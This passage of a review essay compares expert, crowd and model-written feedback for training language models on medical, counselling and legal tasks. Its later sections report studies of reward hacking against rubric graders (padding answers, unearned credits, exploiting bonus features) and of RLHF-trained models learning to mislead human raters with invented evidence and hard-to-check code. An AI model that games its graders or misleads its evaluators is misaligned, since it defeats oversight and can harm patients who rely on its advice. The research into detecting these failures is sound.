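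The later runs with rubrics improved scores on new questions, but that doesn't rule out an approval-imitating policy. Some features of approved answers, such as advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist, earn points on almost any medical question. A model could learn to add that advice everywhere and score better on thousands of unseen conversations without making any more use of the facts of each case.

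The pilot is also an imperfect comparison with the main runs. It had fewer than half as many questions, and GPT-5.1 wrote the answers it used. The result therefore does not show that imitating physicians' own writing would also fail, although Gunjal and colleagues did get poor results when they trained a model directly on expert answers.

### Physicians' criteria, physicians' answers and neither

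Gunjal and colleagues compared more sources of reward than anyone else discussed here. They trained on one part of HealthBench and tested on another, scoring the answers with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | Score on held-out HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Supervised imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10, with no other guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader gives a mark after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
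| Model writes a rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians write the rubric | 34.8% |
| Model writes a rubric from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics produced a score 1.1 points lower than training with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because the same group of physicians had written the test. But a gap that small could easily be chance with 1,000 test conversations, so the two methods probably did about equally well.

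Giving the model that wrote the rubrics access to reference answers added 3.9 points. Gunjal and colleagues take this as evidence that human guidance matters. An expert can apparently supply that guidance by answering the question, and a language model can then turn the answer into criteria. The expert's answer need not score especially well on the test. *Rubricon* found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly under HealthBench's own expert rubrics, so it treats them only as examples.

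But the model also reached 32.0% with rubrics that used no expert input, 8.1 points higher than with unguided marks. Having explicit criteria for each question made a larger difference than basing those criteria on expert input.

Yang and colleagues found the same order on a smaller scale. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.8% on HealthBench's health-data tasks when the reward was a single general criterion about following instructions, 32.1% when GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and 34.5% with the 29 physician-derived principles. They describe the last result as competitive with training on the physicians' full rubrics. The health-data set has only 477 conversations, including those used for training, so the 2.4-point gap between the last two scores is not strong evidence for the physicians' contribution.

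The source of the reward also changed how long the answers were. They averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words) before training, 601 after training on fixed general criteria, 425 after training on physicians' rubrics and 364 after training on the 29 principles, one of which penalizes long answers. Different rewards can therefore produce differences that anyone can measure without medical training, but a difference in length shows only that the criteria treated length differently.

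### Criteria for pairs that mislead

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for human criteria. They tested how well reward models and other automatic judges could pick the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs from general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They did not train a policy.

The answer pairs were chosen to be hard for a judge who favors surface features. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Expert annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no checks for each prompt without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer kept only those that two annotators agreed on.

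Ordinary reward models did about as well as chance. ArmoRM, for example, chose correctly 50.3% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, judging without a rubric, did so 40.2% of the time. Judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with generated ones. More compute brought little further improvement when judges wrote their own rubrics, so it didn't close the gap.

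Two differences probably explain why human criteria helped so much here and so little in the experiments with HealthBench. The judges in *RubricBench* had no reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues found to be a useful substitute for expert-written rubrics. *RubricBench* also consists largely of discordant pairs, and experts have little chance to make a difference when a training set or test contains few of them.

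The 27-point gap is therefore a poor guide to everyday questions, though a better guide to the kind of error that a developer would hire experts to prevent. The gap also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from professional expertise, because a careful person without qualifications could write many of the checks, such as one that a walking tour for elderly people should include rests.

### Rubrics that models write by agreement

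Zhu and colleagues varied which language models wrote the rubrics, and no expert wrote or edited any of them. All four runs used the same 5,166 prompts in the same order, with the same starting model, grader, random seed and training schedule. In each of the first three runs, a different language model wrote the criteria. In the fourth, all three models wrote criteria independently, and another model kept only those that all three had proposed.

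| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 |
| Criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 |

Replacing one language model with another moved the score by up to 2.5 points, more than the 1.7 points by which the physicians' edits moved it in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies differ in their questions and length of training.

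Agreement between models helped more than choosing a particular model. Further changes to the scoring raised the result to 39.0, well above the 22.9 that Lyu and colleagues got from physician-revised rubrics. One of these changes gave a negative mark to wrong statements, which the simpler scheme had treated the same as omissions.

Experts did not contribute to the reward. Two medical experts compared finished rubrics without knowing where they came from, and both rated those from the full procedure as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. Neither expert wrote a rubric, so the comparison cannot show how rubrics written by these experts would have compared.

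The same runs are a reason for caution in using HealthBench-Hard to measure medical ability. Training with the agreed criteria and simple scoring raised the HealthBench-Hard score by 26 points, but accuracy on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, rose only from 57.5% to 58.0%. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, fell from 76.4% to 64.8%. The model's score on a test of following formatting instructions also fell, from 87.3% to 45.3%. The full method recovered most of that loss.

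Other researchers have removed people from the reward. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model combines several of its own answers into a reference answer, writes yes-or-no criteria from it, and trains on those criteria. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) chooses between answers using two automatic scores, one from a second language model and one for whether an explanation logically implies the correct answer. After training on subjects that included medicine and law, the implication score rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. Because this score was part of the reward, its rise shows that training worked as intended, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer the explanations.

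### Preferences for counselling

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduces a mental health preference dataset called PsyCoPref. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply to a client, including empathy, safety, and support for the client's own decisions. Language models answered 26,483 client messages, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. In each preference pair, the preferred answer had an average score at least one point higher than the other.

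The experts defined the standard, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. Two professional therapists checked a random sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92%, and the other on 85%.

The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a general collection of preferences, and then on HelpSteer2 and PsyCoPref together. Adding PsyCoPref raised accuracy on held-out PsyCoPref pairs from 81.6% to 97.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 81.7% to 97.5% for one with 8 billion. On a general test of reward models, the gains were 2.5 and 0.6 points, respectively.

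GPT-4o labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the gain of 16 points may overstate the effect of expert standards. The reward models agreed with GPT-4o more often than the therapists did, so they had probably learned its labelling patterns along with the principles. The comparison also added data instead of replacing it, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. A test labelled only by therapists would be needed to show whether the trained models had moved closer to professional judgment.

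The researchers then trained policies, mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In their most successful version, a reward model repeatedly ranked sets of eight new answers from the policy, and the best and worst of each set became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model's replies beat GPT-4o's own 87.0% of the time, up from 29.3% before training.

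Some of that success came from longer replies. When the researchers asked the trained model for replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the figure fell to 77.0%. The therapists also preferred the trained model overall, but found it less clear than GPT-4o when its length was not limited. No policy learned from HelpSteer2 alone, so this part of the study cannot show what a policy gains from learning professional principles instead of general preferences.

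### Preferences for legal work

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used experts for the test and a machine for the training labels. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics for Chinese legal tasks, such as predicting sentences and drafting indictments. A program or a language model scored answers against the rubrics, and a human annotator then checked each pair of answers. The researchers kept 1,331 pairs on which the annotator agreed with the automatic score.

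The training data were about 39,000 other pairs, mostly from legal examinations. GPT-5.2 scored the answers against official reference answers, so any expertise in the training signal came from those references. The table shows how often each type of reward model then chose the right answer in the human-checked pairs.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked to judge | 75.7% | 65.8% |
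| Trained to give each answer a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write out its judgment | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Untrained model with the reference answer in view | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Huang and colleagues call the gains limited and inconsistent. One kind of training made the newer model's judgments slightly worse, and the other improved them by 3.3 points. Showing the model the reference answer helped twice as much as the better kind of training. The older model gained 5 to 7 points from training, so the legal pairs were of some use, but they seem to have added little to the newer model's existing ability.

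The legal and counselling results may differ more because of the tests than because of the professions. In PsyCoPref, the same model labelled the training and test data, and accuracy rose by 16 points. In the legal study, people checked the test labels, and the results were mixed. A developer who tests a reward model only on labels from the same source as its training data could easily overestimate how much professional judgment it has learned.

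Even with human checking, the better answers in the legal test set were a third longer on average than the worse ones, so a judge that simply chose the longer answer would have had some success.

### An experiment with matched labels

None of these studies trained one policy on experts' labels and another on crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs of answers. This experiment would need no new methods, and most of the data for a medical version already exist. Lyu and colleagues have a user's label and three physicians' labels for each of their 7,034 pairs.

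Researchers would train one reward model on the users' labels and a second on the physicians'. They would use one randomly chosen physician's label per pair, because a majority vote of three would give the physicians an advantage unrelated to expertise. They would then train a separate policy with each reward model, keeping the starting model, prompts, KL penalty and number of updates the same.

A third condition could separate bias from noise by training a policy on the physicians' labels after flipping enough of them at random that they match the originals only as often as the users' labels do. This policy should resemble the one trained on users' labels if users want what physicians want but make more mistakes, and should differ from it if users share a preference for something else, such as reassurance.

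Each condition would need several training runs, since two policies trained on identical data can differ by chance. If the source of the labels made no difference, four policies trained on physicians' labels would all outscore four trained on users' labels in only one experiment in 70. With one policy of each kind, the physician-trained policy would score higher half the time.

The test should use new discordant pairs, on which a different panel of physicians and a group of lay raters choose opposite answers. If the same physicians supplied the training labels and judged the test, a high score might only show that the policy had learned their personal habits.

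Researchers can test a policy on a pair of answers by comparing its probability for each answer with the starting model's, to see which answer training favoured more. According to the formula for the trained policy, that answer has the higher reward. The policy would agree with the physicians on more than 50% of the pairs if it had absorbed their preferences, on less than 50% if it had absorbed lay preferences, and on 50% if it leaned neither way.

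The number of pairs depends on how small a lean the researchers want to detect. To tell 60% agreement from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they would need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

pairs. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting 55% agreement would take about 780 pairs. To compare the two policies directly, researchers would count only the pairs on which they disagree, and would need 194 of those if the policy trained by physicians sided with the panel in 60% of them.

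Finding 194 discordant pairs would take more work than judging them. In MultiPref, both experts preferred one answer and both crowdworkers preferred the other in only about 265 of 10,461 pairs. At that rate, both groups would have to judge roughly 7,600 pairs to find 194. Medical questions may produce more disagreement than general ones. Researchers could also screen for likely cases first, as *RubricBench* does. They could look for pairs in which the answer that seems medically worse is much longer or more confident, and ask both groups to judge only those.

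## Experiments that follow a policy as it is trained against rubrics

Scores from before and after training show that a policy changed, but not how it came to earn more reward. Some researchers therefore save copies of the policy at regular intervals during training and have separate judges score each copy. If the training reward keeps rising while the judges' scores stall or fall, the policy is *reward hacking*, which means it earns more reward without a matching gain in the quality the reward was meant to measure.

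In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, against rubrics written by language models. They used 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,806 science prompts. The two runs in each field differed only in the grader. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more. A panel of three more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in the training, scored copies of the model saved during training against the same rubrics.

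### Two ways to earn an undeserved reward

The invented rubric for the jaw-pain question has four criteria, and the one with the most weight requires the answer to tell the user to call emergency services now. If an answer says only that jaw pain with sweating "deserves prompt attention", a careless grader might still mark that criterion as met.

Suppose another answer meets all four criteria but adds eight paragraphs about dental problems and suggests climbing the stairs again to see if the pain returns. That suggestion is dangerous, but no criterion penalizes it, so even a perfect grader would have to give the answer full marks.

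A better grader would prevent the first error but not the second, which comes from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues set out to measure the two separately.

### Credit for what the answer leaves out

To find grading errors, they compared copies of the policy saved 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria the grader had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

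$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members judge that the answer does not meet it. Otherwise each is 0.

Suppose at step 100 the policy answers the jaw-pain question with sympathy and ibuprofen. At step 125 it is still sympathetic, but says that such pain can come from the heart, advises against ibuprofen for now, and tells the user to take the pain seriously.

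| Criterion | Weight | Grader, step 100 | Grader, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 1.0 | not met | met | not met |
| Avoids offering a painkiller in place of emergency care | 0.9 | not met | met | met |
| Explains that these symptoms can come from the heart | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
| Acknowledges the user's worry | 0.3 | met | met | met |

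The new credits have a total weight of 2.6, and the panel rejects 1.0 of it, so the exploitation rate is about 38%. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the rate over all the criteria for 300 test prompts in each field.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

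The rate could rise even if the policy were not learning to exploit the grader's mistakes. If real improvements become rarer while the grader makes the same number of random mistakes, those mistakes will make up a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes would not keep raising the training reward, and with the weak grader it rose almost to the end of training, while the panel's marks had stopped improving by about the middle. HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, gave a similar result.

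| Training step | Panel's score, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues report a loss of a quarter, but a fifth is what follows from their published scores. With the strong grader, the policy kept almost all of its gain.

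The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had merely implied. In 29%, the answer discussed the right topic without making the required point. The weak grader produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

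The two graders had scored much closer together in an ordinary accuracy test. Medical experts had marked about 3,200 criteria on answers from older models, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with the experts' using macro F1 (the same measure of agreement as in PRBench, but out of 100). The weak grader scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. Even a four-point difference, which a developer might accept to save money, can have large effects in training because the policy produces more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

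The members of the reference panel scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same test, about the same as the strong grader. The panel may therefore be wrong when it rejects a credit that the strong grader gave. Requiring all three members to agree makes this less likely, but all three can make the same mistake. The 15% to 21% measures disagreement between language models, and a physician might agree with either the panel or the strong grader.

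### Criteria that reward adding more

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives their average ratings on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench conversations.

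| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The judges' instructions explain part of this reversal. The judges had no rubric for the question, but the researchers told them to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A different instruction might have produced a smaller reversal.

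The factual rating also depended on the number of errors in an answer, not the share of its claims that were wrong. An answer with five or more false claims was supposed to get the lowest mark. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, so it could contain more errors even if each sentence was as reliable as before. A lower rating therefore doesn't mean that the policy's medical knowledge got worse. More errors would still be bad for patients, since one wrong dose can hurt someone even in an otherwise correct answer.

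Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. *Presence-based criteria* give credit for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. *Absence-based criteria* give credit for avoiding something, such as a false statement. In the jaw-pain rubric, only the item about painkillers is absence-based, and it has 31% of the weight.

A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor. An approval-imitating policy would probably add such advice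 everywhere.

The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every mistake a bad one might make. Training on such a list tends to reward longer answers, since each extra sentence might earn a point and will rarely lose one.

However, the evidence that this imbalance made the answers worse is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts from eight saved copies of the policy and found that answers meeting more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The share of claims that were false showed almost no correlation with presence-based criteria. To test the explanation, researchers would have to train one policy with the existing rubric weights and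 another with much more weight on avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it.

They also trained only one policy in each setting, so the size of these effects could change in a second run. Language models wrote all the training rubrics, so the study cannot show directly what happens when physicians write them. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, presence-based criteria have 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%, which suggests that physicians' rubrics also favour adding content, though less strongly.

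The disagreement between judges was smaller on HealthBench too. Among the 718 conversations where neither set of judges called a tie, judges using the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained policy 68% of the time, and judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model 57% of the time. The smaller disagreement could mean that better-balanced rubrics are harder to exploit, but the policy also had less opportunity to adapt to the physicians' criteria because it was trained on the machine-written rubrics.

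### Taking on the rubric or the judgment behind it

Having three advanced models mark every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the policy itself. They show the policy the rubric for a question and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with the rubric in view and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference:

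$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\right]$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in answer $y$. If every token had a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap would be $\ln 0.45 - \ln 0.60 \approx -0.29$. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

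In all four runs, this measure correlated closely with the panel's marks (0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest mark. With the weak graders, it stopped improving midway through training, while the graders' scores gave no reason to stop training. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to end a run.

Despite the name, the policy may absorb only the rubric's list of contents rather than a standard. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, but the judges without rubrics rated the final policy below the untrained model. A policy can match a rubric perfectly and still ignore something an expert cares about if the rubric leaves it out.

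The rubric also contains much of the answer. Nearly half of the weight in the medical rubrics is on specific statements, such as what happens to the volume of blood plasma in pregnancy. Before training, the model earned 0.75 from the panel when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Without the rubric, no saved copy in the medical run with the weak grader scored above 0.38. The model could copy the required facts from the rubric, so the 0.75 shows that it can follow instructions, but not how much medicine it knew.

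A better test of judgment would use criteria that the policy never trained on. Physicians could write twelve criteria for a question, and the developer could train on six of them, chosen at random. A policy that had learned the physicians' judgment should also do better on the other six, including those that require it to leave something out. The HealthBench results come close to this test, with the score rising from 0.214 to 0.316 on criteria not used in training. But most of those criteria also reward including content, so a policy that had only learned to write longer answers could have gained points on them.

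### Training on physicians' own criteria

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with HealthBench's physician-written criteria as the reward, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. Three stronger models scored the policy on separate test conversations. With both graders, the training reward rose while the stronger models' score fell, so having physicians write the criteria was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

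In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The physicians' criterion requires the policy to ask where the patient lives, since that information is missing. The policy only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still gave it credit.

Fan and Yoon also had another model delete the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the other model deleted only general remarks, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore made the graders less likely to give credit, but the effect was smaller than it should have been. Some of the answers may have lacked the required content from the start, leaving nothing to delete.

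The proposed repair pairs each training question with a second version that changes one important fact, such as the patient's age, and has its own rubric. The grader must check separately whether the answer contains the required content and whether that content is supported. During training, the method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails and rewrites vague criteria.

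On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, three models trained with this method scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without these repairs, produced most of that gain for two of the models and slightly exceeded it for the third. With only one run per setting, it is hard to know how much the repairs contributed.

In a further experiment, Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the finished rubric from the start, without revising the rubric during training. The new policy achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on HealthBench-Hard. If other researchers find the same, experts' time might be better spent correcting a rubric as the policy changes than perfecting it beforehand. Fan and Yoon also mention simpler fixes by others, such as randomly leaving out criteria during training.

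### Which weaknesses a policy finds

It is hard to tell when reward hacking begins in ordinary training, because nobody knows the grader's weaknesses in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding known weaknesses. They gave answers a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a closing blessing, and recorded the score with and without the bonus. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, three of them on HealthBench.

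The policy exploited the irrelevant feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it. On HealthBench, blessings were about equally common in good and bad early answers, and the policy began to exploit them around step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy didn't begin to exploit it until about step 460. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that experts' labels could make some surface features easier to find, such as length where correct answers are usually longer.

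Wang and colleagues also built a language-model detector that compares early and late answers in the training logs. It found the start of the hacking in all six runs, with an average error of about 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three runs. The detector doesn't fix the hacking it finds, and the "clean" score used to judge it also comes from a language model, which may have weaknesses too.

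Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, many of them in mathematics and programming, where correct answers are easier to establish. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In an experiment by Lv and others, reversing the reward on 40% of maths questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In an experiment by Egashira and others, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the policy could learn to write the word. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most fixes against only one kind of error, so a fix that works against random mistakes may fail against a weakness the policy can exploit.

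This is the same as the distinction between bias and noise in human judges. A policy could learn to exploit a physician who always approves answers that end with "see your doctor if symptoms persist", but not the random mistakes of a tired colleague, even if those were more frequent.

### Wrong answers that become harder to detect

Before rubrics became common, researchers had studied whether training can lead models to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem, and people had ten minutes to judge each program.

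For reading, the reward came from two models of human judgments. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had noticed that human raters usually ran a few easy tests, so they imitated the raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

Training made raters approve more answers in all three settings, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The raters also approved many more of the wrong ones.

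| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

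Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that it cut off the passages so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

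When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, although accuracy then barely improved. The missing text therefore does not explain the whole difference. They reran only the setting with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the tests with human raters. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited on purpose, because people in practice also judge answers without checking everything.

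The corrected experiment is encouraging for expert feedback. A reward model that is not given the passage lacks information it needs to judge an answer, as does a crowdworker who has never heard of referred heart pain. Doctors' labels can supply the missing knowledge, but the reward model must also be able to connect those labels to the facts of the case.

Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so we don't know whether experts would be misled less. Their programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, and they still accepted many more wrong programs after the model was trained. In the reading task, most raters described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, while the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Time may therefore have mattered as much as qualifications.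 Experts who judge answers for a living, such as Lyu and colleagues' physicians, are often short of time too.

To see what experts might change, suppose a model gives 600 correct and 400 wrong answers out of 1,000. Doctors and lay raters would both accept every correct answer, but doctors would also accept 5% of the wrong ones and lay raters 40%. Training then multiplies the odds of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one by 19.

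| | Wrong answers after training | Share of those that the same judges accept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on doctors' approval | 6% | 50% |
| Trained on lay approval | 22% | 93% |

Training on doctors' feedback leaves far fewer errors in the model's answers, but the share of errors that doctors miss rises from 5% to 50%, because training removes only the ones they notice. A developer who asked similar doctors to check the finished model would find only half of its remaining errors. Finding the rest would take a different check, such as giving the doctors more time or comparing the answers with patients' outcomes.

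## Tests that change the facts or the presentation of a case

A doctor who reads one answer can judge whether it suits the patient, but not whether the policy would have given the same answer to a patient with a different problem. A *paired test* checks this by giving the policy two versions of a case. A grounded policy changes its advice when the versions differ only in one decisive fact, and keeps it the same when they differ only in tone, length or spelling.

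### Four versions of the jaw-pain question

Changing both the facts and the presentation gives four versions of the jaw-pain case. In all of them, a 58-year-old has an aching jaw and asks which painkiller to take. In two, the ache began while the user was carrying boxes upstairs, and the user is sweating. In the other two, it began after a dentist pulled a tooth yesterday, and the jaw hurts only when the user bites. In each pair, one user plays the problem down ("it's probably nothing") and the other is frightened ("I'm really scared").

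| Policy | Boxes and sweating, played down | Boxes and sweating, frightened | Tooth out, played down | Tooth out, frightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows surface preference | Painkiller | Ambulance | Painkiller | Ambulance |
| Approval-imitating | Ambulance | Ambulance | Ambulance | Ambulance |
| Grounded | Ambulance | Ambulance | Painkiller, and when to ring the dentist | Painkiller, and when to ring the dentist |

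The predictions for surface preference assume that the policy has learned to go along with the user's mood, as it might if raters reward agreement. A lawyer could build the same four versions around the date a client received a notice, and a financial adviser around how soon a client needs the money.

Real policies can answer the same message differently each time, so researchers have to send each version repeatedly and compare rates. Suppose a policy recommends an ambulance in 80%, 95%, 10% and 45% of its answers to the four versions, in the order of the table. Changing the facts moves the average rate by 60 percentage points (from 27.5% to 87.5%), and changing the tone moves it by 25 points (from 45% to 70%). For a fully grounded policy, these differences would be 100 points and 0 points.

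Asking only once per version would make random variation look like sensitivity to the change. A policy that recommends an ambulance 70% of the time, whatever the user writes, would give different advice on the two versions in 42% of trials (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Writing the versions takes medical knowledge too. A sense of dread can be a symptom of a heart attack, so a doctor has to confirm that the frightened message calls for the same advice as the calm one. The test also needs to change more than one fact, because a policy that reacts only to the word "sweating" would pass on all four versions here.

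### Exam questions without the right option

Several studies have applied this logic to medical exams. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". The patient description and the wrong options stayed the same. A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68.

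All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the article's text and table differ on how much each one lost.

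Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions, so a drop suggests that it relies on familiar patterns. But the changed question is also harder. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, and a candidate who would have picked "reassurance" must now be sure that none of the other three options is right. Doctors might also do worse on the changed version, but none took both. Comparing the models is more informative, because they all faced the same extra difficulty and some lost four times as much as others.

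*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) reports a related test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The models answered 2,576 exam questions with the answer options and again without them, and a language model marked the free-text answers against the official ones. Without the options, average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 percentage points.

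Some of that fall is unrelated to reasoning. A question that asks "which of the following" may have several good answers once the list is gone, and people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one. Still, the options evidently helped the models a great deal, especially the two medically specialised ones. Without the options, MedGemma 4B lost 40.0 points and MedGemma 27B lost 37.6, which Nananukul and Kejriwal take as a sign that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But on MedBullets, a set of cases written for board preparation, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, about the average.

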